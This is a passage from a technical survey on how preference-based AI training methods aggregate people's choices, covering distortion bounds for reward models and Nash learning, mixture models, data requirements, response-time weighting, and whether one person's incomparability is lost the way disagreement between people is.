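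Noise would distinguish these two populations, because b would win about 61% of the votes in the first and 39% in the second. But other pairs have the same win rate even with noise. The 70–30 population above gives 48.3% of its votes to a, and so does a population in which everyone has a gap of about −0.07, even though the mean gap in the 70–30 population is positive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result for people who never err, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice with at least two types of people. Halpern and colleagues note that average utility would be identifiable if the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with the utility gap, because the average probability would then depend only on the average gap. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so this could hold only over a limited range of gaps. Data linking several choices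 to the same person can also help identify average utility.

An even vote can also come from people who find the two options incomparable and pick at random, and they have no utility gap to average.

### Adding up different people's utilities

Calling the vote "wrong" in these examples when it departs from expected utility assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's. People's choices alone don't justify this assumption. Multiplying all the utilities of the people who value b at −1 in the first population by 5 lowers the expected utility of b from +1 to −1 without changing what any of them would choose. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Most of us make such comparisons anyway. The Pell Grant example is persuasive because money for college seems to matter more to a poor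 student than a few irrelevant lines do to a rich one.

Models of noisy choice put everyone on one scale by assuming that people who choose more consistently care more. This assumption is also questionable. An annotator who reads every answer twice will choose more consistently than a hurried colleague with equally strong feelings, so the model will assign the careful annotator larger utility gaps.

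Even if utilities are comparable, the mean may not be the right thing to maximise. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. One way to express this preference is to multiply people's utilities together, which for two people gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

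Shirali and colleagues reply that comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so adding 10 to one person's utility for every answer changes none of that person's choices. If we do this for the person who values the second answer at 1, the products become 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, which reverses their order, while the means remain equal. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities always keeps the same ranking after such shifts, and they think unequal weights would need a strong justification. This is a good reason to prefer the mean when comparisons are the only evidence, but it does not show that an equal distribution has no value.

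### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) accept average utility as the goal in *Distortion of AI Alignment* and ask how far a training method can fall short of it. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means a population could lose half of the achievable average utility.

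Each person's utility u for an option lies between 0 and 1. The person chooses option a over option b with probability σ(s(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function and s measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At s = 4.6, a person picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons. The number of comparisons is unlimited.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose s = 4.6 and 18.7% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81.3% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pairwise vote then comes out even, so with one comparison per person no method can identify the special option. That option has an expected utility of 0.187, and every other option has 0.081. If there are many options, a guess will almost certainly miss the special one and achieve less than half of the best possible expected utility.

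The reason is again the shape of the logistic curve. Its slope is steepest at zero, so a weak preference moves the vote more per unit of utility than a strong one. Let k be the slope at zero divided by the average slope out to the largest possible gap. It works out to

k = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is 2.34 at s = 4.6 and close to s/2 when s is large. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below k. Nash learning, which optimises win probabilities directly without a scalar score, achieves exactly k.

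A reward model can do worse than Nash learning. Without a penalty for drift, training ends up at the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues show that this option's distortion is at most k². Their proof uses the curve's slope twice. First, the Borda winner gets at least half the votes against a randomly drawn opponent, so the average opponent's expected utility is at most k times the winner's. Second, the best option scores no higher than the winner against those opponents, and converting that comparison into utilities can add another factor of k. At s = 4.6 the bound is about 5.5, so the trained model keeps at least 18% of the achievable utility. For large s, the distortion is at least about s in some populations, twice as much as with Nash learning. In the classic setting where people never err, Borda's distortion is infinite.

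The penalty for drift can make the loss much larger. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three options. At s = 10, suppose almost everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but 2 people in 10,000 value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, with 2.45 wins per 10,000 contests against 2.23 for a. If c appears in the comparisons 50,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted scores of a and b depend mainly on these rare wins, and b scores higher than a. This would be harmless if the model could produce c. But if the model starts by writing a and b equally often, and c so rarely that the penalty keeps c rare, training moves it to b, whose expected utility is 0.0002, instead of a, whose expected utility is 0.1. Losses of this kind can grow exponentially with s.

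### A more favourable result

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the options people compare and the options the starting model writes. They studied a version of the method that clips extreme reward scores before training. Let B be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an option appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order s × B, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it is of order s, which is the best possible up to a constant.

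The two papers are consistent, because Gölz and colleagues left the matched case open and their exponential example needs an extreme mismatch. If the starting model in the illustration wrote c even once in a billion answers, training would use much of its permitted drift to make the model write c more often, and the loss would fall from a factor of about 500 to about 1.3. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the favourable bound requires clipped rewards, s of at least 1, unlimited comparisons, and pairs whose two options both come independently from the starting model.

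| Method and conditions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least k, about s/2 for large s |
| Nash learning | k |
| Reward model, no drift penalty | at most k², and at least about s for large s |
| Reward model, drift penalty and mismatched comparisons | can grow exponentially with s |
| Reward model, drift penalty and clipped scores, matched comparisons | of order s |
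| Reward model, drift penalty and pairs not drawn independently | no bound |

Developers come close to the matched case if they collect comparisons between fresh answers from the model they are about to train, but may not if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. The last row also matters in practice, since Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. "Best possible up to a constant" still allows a large loss, because even the exact optimum at s = 4.6 guarantees only 43% of the achievable utility.

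Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for the training data. The simulated choosers always picked the coffee they had rated higher, so s was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The researchers trained with Nash learning rather than a reward model. For each of six overlapping groups, they compared the utility the group received with the utility of its best fixed mix of coffees within the drift limit. For the worst-served group, the best mix gave on average 1.28 times the utility the group received. Serving the four coffees at random gave a ratio of only 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility across all respondents but lowered it for several of the groups.

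## Mixture and latent-class models, and the data they need

A single score per option makes a divided population look as if everyone shared one weak preference. The standard alternative in economics and marketing is a mixture model, in which pooled choices come from several utility functions in unknown proportions.

In the simplest kind, the population consists of K latent classes, unobserved groups whose members share a utility function. Class k makes up a share w(k) of the population and has its own scores r_k. The chance that a beats b is then a weighted sum of Bradley–Terry probabilities:

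p(a,b) = Σ w(k) / (1 + exp(−(r_k(a) − r_k(b)))), summing over the K classes.

A latent-class model with two classes describes the population in which 70% of people value a at 1 less than b and 30% value it at 4 more. Each class follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but no single set of scores recovers the two groups from their pooled votes.

Mixed logit is the continuous form. Each option has a list of features x, such as detail and warmth, and each person has a list of weights β on those features. The weights vary across the population with density f, so

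p(a,b) = ∫ f(β) / (1 + exp(−β·(x(a) − x(b)))) dβ.

If f is concentrated on K points, mixed logit reduces to the latent-class model. Economists were using mixed logit by 1980 to study demand for cars.

A mixture makes different predictions from a single set of scores once people choose among three options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about buses that grew out of the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's model. In one version, riders choose among a blue bus and two red buses run by different companies. Half of them prefer red, half prefer blue, and nobody cares which company runs a red bus. Every pair of buses then splits the vote evenly, so all three get the same Bradley–Terry score. Equal scores predict that each bus attracts a third of riders and that the red buses together attract two thirds. A model with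 a red-loving class and a blue-loving class correctly predicts that the red buses together attract half.

In 2000 Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as we like, given suitable features and a suitable f. The theorem guarantees that such an f exists, but not that anyone can find it from the data. Because a mixed logit can imitate almost any pattern of random utility, a good fit is also weak evidence that the groups in the model are real.

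### Fitting the classes

To fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each class, we need to know who belongs to it, but to work out who probably belongs where, we need each class's scores. The expectation-maximisation algorithm therefore starts from a guess and alternates between these two steps.

Suppose every question offers a short answer and a long one. Our current guess is that there are two equally large classes, which pick the short answer 80% and 30% of the time. Someone picks the short answer three times out of three. The chance of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 in the first class and 0.3³ = 0.027 in the second, so this person belongs to the first class with probability 0.512/0.539, or 95%. Someone who picks two short answers and one long one belongs to it with probability 67%. In general, person i's probability of belonging to class k is

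g(i,k) = w(k) × P_k(i's choices) / Σ w(l) × P_l(i's choices), summing over all classes l,

where P_k is the probability of those choices under class k's current scores.

In the second step, we set each class's new share w(k) to the average of g(i,k) over all people, then refit each class's scores to all the comparisons, weighting person i's comparisons by g(i,k). We repeat the two steps until the estimates barely change. No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts usually try several starting guesses. They also have to choose the number of classes, K.

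*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) adapts the algorithm to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The adapted version trains one language model for each class and needs a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. Pooled data do not include this record.

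The algorithm will run on one comparison per person, but the result means little because it depends on the starting values. Suppose the votes split evenly between a short and a long answer, and we start with two equal classes that pick the short answer 80% and 20% of the time. Someone who picked the short answer belongs to the first class with probability 0.8, and someone who picked the long one with probability 0.2. Refitting with those weights gives the same two classes. Starting at 60% and 40% also leaves the classes unchanged, and both pairs fit the votes equally well.

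### What a second answer adds

Asking more people or more questions doesn't necessarily help if each person still answers only once. Suppose half of a population prefers a to b and c to d, and the other half has the reverse preferences. In a second population, people also split evenly on both questions, but someone's answer to one is unrelated to the answer to the other. These are the shares who would give each pair of answers:

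| Answers | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 50% | 25% |
| a and d | 0% | 25% |
| b and c | 0% | 25% |
| b and d | 50% | 25% |

Each question alone splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so telling them apart requires two answers per person. The difference is then easy to detect, even if people make mistakes. If everyone picks their own favourite 90% of the time, 41% of the first population still choose both a and c, compared with 25% of the second.

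Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general point with a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. For any two answers, one half's chance of choosing the first equals the other half's chance of choosing the second. The overall vote is therefore even for every pair, whatever β is, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent.

Asking people the same question twice also helps distinguish lasting disagreement between them from inconsistency in their own answers. Saravanan and colleagues code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and measure lasting disagreement by the variance of people's average answers. This variance is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. In an evenly split vote, two different people disagree half the time. If everyone has a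 favourite and picks it 90% of the time, one person's two answers differ 18% of the time. The difference is 32 percentage points, so the variance is 0.64. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and the variance is zero.

This calculation assumes that the second answer is fresh. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will look more decided than they are. Repeats also can't distinguish people who choose at random because they find the options incomparable from people whose judgment is noisy. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain reveals how often they have no strict preference, while repeats reveal lasting disagreement, and that neither method can replace the other.

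### How many comparisons are enough?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what one or two comparisons per person can determine when utility is a weighted sum of features, in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. With two features, such as detail and warmth, we can draw a person's weights as an arrow on a plane. The difference between two answers is also an arrow, and the person prefers the first answer if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's weight arrow has length 1 and that researchers can ask about differences in any direction. They also assume in their main proofs that people never err, but state that the results for several comparisons extend to Bradley–Terry choices.

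Suppose we ask one person about differences in many random directions and average the directions that get a yes, counting each no as zero. By symmetry, the average points in the same direction as the person's arrow. With two features, its length is 1/π. If we ask a different person each time, we get 1/π times the average of people's arrows, which is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility.

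This is consistent with the earlier result that pooled comparisons do not determine average utility, because that result depends on populations in which some people care more than others. Giving every arrow the same length rules out those populations.

One comparison per person is not enough to measure reliably how divided people are. Suppose half the population wants as much detail as possible and half wants as little as possible. Every question splits evenly, but it would also split evenly if people were divided in this way about warmth instead. A very detailed answer is divisive only in the first population and a very warm one only in the second, so a developer who wanted to avoid divisive answers could not tell which to avoid.

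Two comparisons per person are enough to measure this spread, and the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, d. Two comparisons per person also determine the entire distribution of arrows. One comparison per person already determines every average that changes sign when all the arrows reverse. Averages that keep their sign, such as the average squared weight on detail, can be built from products of two quantities that change sign, and a pair of answers from one person provides such products.

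However, the full distribution takes much more data to estimate. Under Ge and colleagues' bounds, estimating the averages of products of four weights requires a number of people that grows roughly as d² if each person makes four comparisons, but as d¹⁴ if each makes two, where d is the number of features. Reward models often use internal representations with thousands of features.

A single graded comparison can also determine the whole distribution. Researchers ask whether one answer is better than another by more than some threshold, rather than only which is better, and almost any threshold works. In the population divided over detail, almost no one would say yes to a question about warmth, while about half would say yes to a question about detail. Many datasets already contain ratings of how strongly people prefer an answer, but the proof requires researchers to control the exact size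 of the difference between two answers. Ge and colleagues also leave open how many people are needed.

### Choosing among three options

Another solution is to show three answers and ask for the best one. Suppose half of a population scores three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. The population as a whole splits evenly on every pair. When choosing among all three, the first half picks them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second half does the reverse. The pooled shares are 44%, 12% and 44%. An indifferent population would choose each answer a third of the time, so the middle answer's low share shows that the population is divided.

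Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. Under the theorem, if utilities are weighted sums of known features and each person's choices follow the logit formula, then one choice per person among three answers determines the distribution of weights across people. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of people and enough variety in the answers' features. Annotators can stay anonymous and answer only once.

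Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that draws new utilities for all the options from a joint normal distribution at each choice. Utilities can be correlated, so someone who loves one film may also love its sequel. With three or more options, pairwise choices never determine these correlations, but best-of-three choices determine both the means and the correlations, up to the arbitrary zero and scale of utility. The number of choices needed grows roughly as the square of the number of options. It can grow much faster if some ordering of three options is rare, because the bound includes the inverse 24th power of a minimum probability for such orderings.

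In the experiments, a model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. In one simulation, all options had the same average utility, but their utilities were strongly correlated. A model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time there, while the same kind of model fitted to pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, models fitted to best-of-three choices usually predicted better than those fitted to pairs, by up to about five percentage points. But they seldom beat an ordinary logit by much, because some items are more popular than others and a single score captures that well.

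The correlations mattered more in choosing a menu. Under the logit, the best two kinds of sushi to offer were two kinds of tuna, which mostly please the same people. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which many people love and many others dislike.

### Using the time people take

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) keeps one anonymous comparison per person and adds the time it took. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence is represented by a point that starts at zero and jitters up and down while drifting at speed v, the person's utility gap between a and b. The person chooses a if the point reaches a threshold h first, and b if it reaches −h first.

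The chance of choosing a is 1/(1 + exp(−2hv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, but people with larger gaps also decide faster. In the 70–30 population, with h = ½ to keep the choice probabilities the same, the 30% who feel strongly decide on average in about half the time the others take. The votes alone favour b, but many of the votes for a are made quickly.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. If we score a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, then multiply each score by its weight, the average for a person with utility gap v is exactly v. Averaging over many people who each answer once then gives the average utility gap, however the gaps vary. The weight depends on h, which they estimate from the fastest responses. In their linear model with unlimited data, the resulting choice has the highest average utility, so the loss described earlier as unavoidable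 disappears.

The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the weights fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the Bradley–Terry fit was already close, at 6 or 7 degrees from the target, and the estimate that used response times reduced the gap to about 4 degrees.

The method assumes that everyone shares the same threshold, which puts different people's utilities on one scale, much as equal arrow lengths do for Ge and colleagues. A cautious annotator who wants more evidence before choosing takes longer, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preference. Response times also include reading time, which is longer for a long contract than for a short poem, however strong the preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard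 preference datasets do not record response times.

### Aiming for the average directly

Shirali and colleagues ask how annotator records could help developers who use DPO or a similar method and want a single language model that maximises average utility.

Their first method uses the approximation given earlier, in which the pooled share depends on the mean gap m and the variance V of gaps across people. Anonymous data cannot determine V, so the method needs pairs of labels from the same person. The chance that one person picks a twice, minus the square of a's overall share, is the variance in people's choice probabilities. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of V. In a simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, and the correction moved the model towards options with higher average utility.

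The correction can also fail. In the 70–30 population, it moves the estimated gap from −0.07 to about −0.12, further from the true mean of +0.5. The minority's preference is so strong that its choice probability lies on the flat part of the curve, where the size of a gap has little effect on choices.

A second method recovers the average exactly if someone from every group labels every pair. Suppose one group has a gap of −1 and another +4. Both choose a in 26.4% of cases and both choose b in 1.3%. The ratio is about 20, or exp(3), where 3 is the sum of the two gaps and so twice their average. This works because a Bradley–Terry chooser's odds of choosing a are the exponential of the gap, and the odds multiply when we count only unanimous votes.

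The method discards every comparison on which the groups disagree, which is 72% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, this waste is unavoidable for any loss that finds the best model directly from such data, if the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities the trained and starting models assign to them. The method also relies on people's mistakes. If nobody erred, two groups with opposite preferences would never vote the same way, and their votes would contribute nothing. Developers can use all the data by fitting a separate reward for each group, averaging the rewards and relabelling the comparisons, but this requires knowing the groups.

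### Variation between people and within a person

Most of these results treat a person's utilities as fixed, or do not say whether the variation lies between people or within them. To see why this matters, suppose a and c are cheap restaurants and b and d are quiet ones. In one town, half the people always care about price and half always care about quiet. In another, each person is equally likely to care about price or quiet on any given evening. If we ask both questions on the same evening, half the people choose a and c in either town. If we ask them on different evenings, the share stays at 50% in the first town but falls to 25% in the second.

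Separating lasting differences between people from passing moods requires answers from the same person on separate occasions, which economists call panel data. Two comparisons in one sitting are not enough, and neither is one choice among three options or one response time.

A standard mixed logit for panel data gives each person one set of weights for all their choices. Stephane Hess and John Rose relaxed this in a 2009 paper by adding a second random term:

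β(i,t) = μ(i) + δ(i,t).

Here μ(i) is person i's usual set of weights, which varies between people, and δ(i,t) is the departure from those weights at choice t. Because μ(i) affects all of a person's choices, it makes those choices resemble one another. The departures don't carry over from one choice to the next, so they make the same person's choices less consistent.

To calculate the probability of one person's record of choices, an analyst must average over δ separately for each choice, multiply the results, and then average over μ. If each average uses 200 random draws, every choice needs 40,000 calculations instead of 200. In 2011, Hess and Train compared several shortcuts on simulated data. Given enough data, the shortcuts recovered differences between people, but only the slowest method adequately separated these from variation within people.

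The second term is also hard to distinguish from the noise that every logit includes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that two-way choices determine a utility gap only relative to the size of the noise, so doubling both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. δ differs from this noise in its pattern. If someone's concern about price varies from day to day, their choices should be less predictable when prices differ a lot than when prices are similar, other things being equal. Detecting this takes many choices per person over a wide range of options. Fatigue and learning can produce similar patterns, and an analyst who models them wrongly may mistake them for changes in taste.

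### After the classes are found

A developer who knows the classes perfectly must still decide what a single model should do. Suppose that 70% of users belong to one class and 30% to another, and that they value three answers as follows:

| Answer | Larger class | Smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

The first answer has the highest average utility, at 7, and the third is best for whichever class does worst. Chidambaram and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest regret, where a class's regret is the utility it loses by not getting its favourite answer. The second answer is best by that rule, because the larger class loses 3 and the smaller class loses 1. All three rules use the same information about the classes, so more data would not settle which is right. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, call the choice a social and policy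 question.

A mixture model also gives every class a complete ranking. It can still reproduce the choices of Raz's undecided musician, who splits evenly between the clarinet and either legal career but always chooses the better-paid of the two legal careers. To do so, it ranks the clarinet above both legal careers half the time and below both the other half. But the fitted model then describes someone who always has a clear favourite and keeps changing it, while the person in Raz's example never had one.

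## Whether one person's incomparability is lost in the same way as disagreement between people

Describing an undecided musician as someone who keeps changing favourites is inaccurate, but it gets the votes right. The inaccuracy does no harm in the fitting step, which doesn't distinguish a person who ranks neither option above the other from two people who rank them in opposite ways. The two cases do differ before fitting, when an interface requires an answer, and afterwards, when someone has to justify the average.

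### The case for one mechanism

The fitted scores depend on p(a,b) and not on the reasons behind it. Two firmly opposed camps and a crowd of people who cannot rank the options could produce identical pooled records, so changing the loss function, penalty or network would not help tell them apart.

In the hidden-context framework of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the context z can combine several things, say a person i and i's state of mind at the time. Count a choice of a as 1 and a choice of b as 0. Then

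p(a,b) = mean over people i of (mean over i's states of mind of i's choice).

Only the outer mean enters the loss. If half the people always choose *a* and the rest never do, the inner means are 1 and 0, and the outer mean is ½. If everyone chooses *a* with probability ½, every inner mean is ½, and the outer mean is still ½.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, treated one person's conflicting criteria as voters. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and May argued that the preferences of a person who goes by several criteria often do too. Cseh and Juhos (2018), in *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem*, report that participants in May's experiment compared prospective partners who each lacked exactly one of intelligence, looks and wealth, and that a significant portion of them gave the same cycle. May concluded that in many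 economic situations no utility function describes an individual's preferences even approximately.

The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, show how such a cycle can arise with three apartments. Apartment 1 has the best location and the highest rent, apartment 2 is the cheapest and smallest, and apartment 3 is the largest and has the worst location. Each ranks second on the remaining criterion. Apartment 1 beats 2 on location and size, 2 beats 3 on location and rent, and 3 beats 1 on rent and size. If a person compares two apartments at a time on a single criterion, drawn at random for each choice, they pick the one that is better on two criteria two-thirds of the time. These proportions match the votes of the three groups in the earlier cycle, and the fitted scores are again all equal.

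In Walasek and Brown's second example, the apartments differ on seven criteria. Apartment 1 beats 2 on five of them, 2 beats 3 on five, and 3 beats 1 on four. Someone who again picks a criterion at random for each comparison would produce average win rates of 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43, so a reward model would put apartment 1 first even though apartment 3 usually beats it. Walasek and Brown get the same order by adding up each apartment's ranks, which amounts to a Borda count with criteria as the voters. They also point out that removing apartment 2 puts apartment 3 ahead of apartment 1. Seven people who each judged by a different criterion would produce the same scores and the same reversal.

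Walasek and Brown extend the parallel to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into one consistent social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and letting no voter dictate the result. Within a person, a dictator would be a criterion that always decides. Arrow worked with rankings because he assumed that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. Walasek and Brown think that many of a single person's values also lack a common scale. Suppose a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a citation measure) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. In their view, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

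### How far the voting analogy goes

Later economists built theories of choice, known as multi-self models, on this idea. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, describe a person who holds several rankings at once, each with its own strength, and combines them by a rule such as Borda's. The main condition on the rule is that a person who would choose an option still chooses it after it moves up in some of the rankings. In other multi-self models, the person applies the rankings in a fixed order, or the selves play a strategic game against each other.

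These models fit choices very easily, which weakens them as evidence. Green and Hojman prove that almost any rule of their kind can produce any pattern of choices if the person may hold any mix of rankings. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) similarly finds that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically cannot test the theory without limiting the number of selves. But with three options and only two motives, such as greed and altruism, Green and Hojman's model can explain why adding a third option draws people to a compromise, but cannot explain a cycle.

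The models also leave the person's welfare uncertain, much as pooled votes leave a population's average utility uncertain. In an earlier paper, *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman inferred a person's conflicting rankings from their choices. Several sets of rankings usually explained the same choices, so the method only bounds how much better or worse off a change would make someone.

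Experiments give mixed support for the idea that criteria vote inside a person. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked 98 students to choose between medical prospects such as these:

| Prospect | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life if you survive | Days of migraine a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

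If each attribute had one vote, B would beat A, C would beat B, and A would beat C. One student gave that cycle in the first set of prospects, and two did in the second. Five students gave the opposite cycle in the first set and six in the second, but the difference between the two cycles was not statistically significant.

The likely reason is that the students cared about the size of each difference. A one-in-three chance of dying at once is a large risk to take for five more years and no migraines, and a simple count of attributes leaves that out. Schmidt and Stolpe also explain how slips can look like cycles. In an earlier study of gambles, one cycle appeared ten times and its opposite three times. But more than three times as many participants had given answers one slip away from the more common cycle as from its opposite, so the imbalance is weak evidence that the cycles reflected real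 preferences.

In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a modern test of May's subject, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. They then compared four models that rule out cycles with four that allow them. The models that rule out cycles described the choices better overall. But Cseh and Juhos cite research by Humphrey in which cycles persisted when people faced the same three choices again, which is hard to explain as mistakes.

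None of this affects the argument from the loss function, which requires only equal win probabilities, not circular preferences. It does suggest that people often weigh their criteria against each other, which voters in an election do not do. The case for a second mechanism starts from the fact that someone who finds two options incomparable has not made a trade-off, unlike someone who has weighed two criteria and reached a verdict.

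### The case for two mechanisms

In the voting analogy, every voter has a ranking of the options, and so does every class in a mixture model. A person who finds two options incomparable has no ranking for that pair, so no mixture of rankings describes that person, even if it predicts the votes well.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model what someone in this position might do when forced to choose. The person judges each option by two criteria and has no settled exchange rate between them. For each choice they improvise one, putting weight w on the first criterion and 1 − w on the second, where w varies randomly around some central value. If a leads b by g₁ on the first criterion and by g₂ on the second, the chance of choosing a is approximately

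Φ(m / (τ|g₁ − g₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, m is a's average lead at the central weight, and τ is the standard deviation of w.

With a central weight of one half and τ = 0.1, a person chooses a 71% of the time if it is ahead by 5 on one criterion and behind by 4 on the other, an average lead of 0.5. If a is ahead by 0.5 on both, the average lead is the same, but the person chooses a every time. The wavering in the first case comes entirely from having to combine the two criteria, and the person may know exactly how the options compare on each. A developer who assumed a single utility with noise would mistake the 71% for carelessness.

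Suppose each person in a population has a fixed weight, and the weights vary between people in the same way that w varied between occasions. The pooled votes would be the same, which again supports the view that both losses happen through one mechanism. But someone with a fixed weight uses the same exchange rate between, say, income and artistry in every choice, whereas the torn person makes one up because the question requires it.

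The information is also lost at a different stage. When two people disagree, each record is correct, since one person prefers a and the other prefers b. Developers lose track of who said which when they pool the records, and keeping annotators' identities would prevent this. When one person is torn between a and b, the record is misleading from the start because it shows a preference that the person does not have. Keeping identities would not fix this, and someone would have to ask the person again and allow "neither" as an answer.

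In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose letting annotators answer "incomparable" instead of choosing an option or declaring a tie. They represent the annotator by a set of utility functions, one for each objective, and treat an option as clearly better only if it is better on all of them. They cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a decision from someone who cannot make one violates that person's rationality. They write that when annotators can decline to choose, a common practice is to blame the annotator's irrationality and discard the comparison.

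Discarding those answers changes the scores. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 prefer a, 10 prefer b and 60 are torn. If the torn people have to choose and split evenly, a wins 60 votes to 40, and the fitted gap is 0.41. If developers drop their answers, a wins 30 votes to 10, and the gap rises to 1.10. No one can tell from the score in either case that most people ranked neither option above the other.

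People who are torn between two options may not choose at random, either. Benavoli and colleagues mention research on two-stage choice, in which people first rule out the clearly worse options and then use a secondary criterion to choose among the rest. If everyone is torn between two pieces of advice and picks the shorter one as a tie-breaker, the shorter one wins every vote. The reward model then gives it a much higher score because of a difference that nobody thought important. Two equal and firmly opposed camps cannot produce a unanimous vote like this, because nobody in them needs a tie-breaker.

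### Two kinds of trade-off

Averaging over people sets one person's interests against another's. In the Pell Grant example, anyone who defends the result has to explain why a small gain to richer students may outweigh a large loss to poorer ones. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. One person can accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but in a society the people who lose may never be the ones who gain.

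Averaging over one person's criteria avoids that objection. If a careers chatbot nudges an undecided musician towards law, the same person gains the income and loses the music. But the average still fixes how much income makes up for the lost music, which the musician has not decided. The developer cannot justify that trade-off by appealing to the musician's preferences, because the musician has none on this point. The developer would be settling a question that the musician might have wanted to settle personally, perhaps by thinking about what kind of life to lead, or simply by committing to one.

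The remedies differ as well. A chatbot can give different answers to two people who disagree, but this doesn't help a person who is torn, because neither answer suits them better. The chatbot could lay out both options for that person and leave the decision open, though people who disagree and hold firm views might find this evasive.

### Is a torn person just unsure?

A torn person sometimes does have a ranking but is too tired, hurried or badly informed to find it. If this were always so, "neither" would be another kind of noise, and the second mechanism would disappear. Drago and colleagues accept that incomparability can come from missing information, an ambiguous question or irrationality in the annotator, as well as from a real conflict between objectives.

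Benavoli and colleagues formalise the sceptic's idea and distinguish it from true incomparability. In their model of limited discernment, a person has a single utility scale but cannot tell two options apart if their values are within σ of each other. Such a person would also say "neither", and a slight improvement to one option might not help them decide, so a single small-improvement test cannot rule out limited discernment.

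A longer series of improvements can distinguish incomparability from a fixed amount of blur on a single scale. Suppose a person is choosing between the clarinet and three legal careers that differ only in pay, and always prefers the better-paid of any two legal careers. If there is one scale, each rise in pay must be worth more than σ, or the person would not notice it. The best- and worst-paid legal careers are then more than 2σ apart, so the clarinet cannot be within σ of both. Someone who remains undecided between the clarinet and each of the three therefore cannot be using such a scale.

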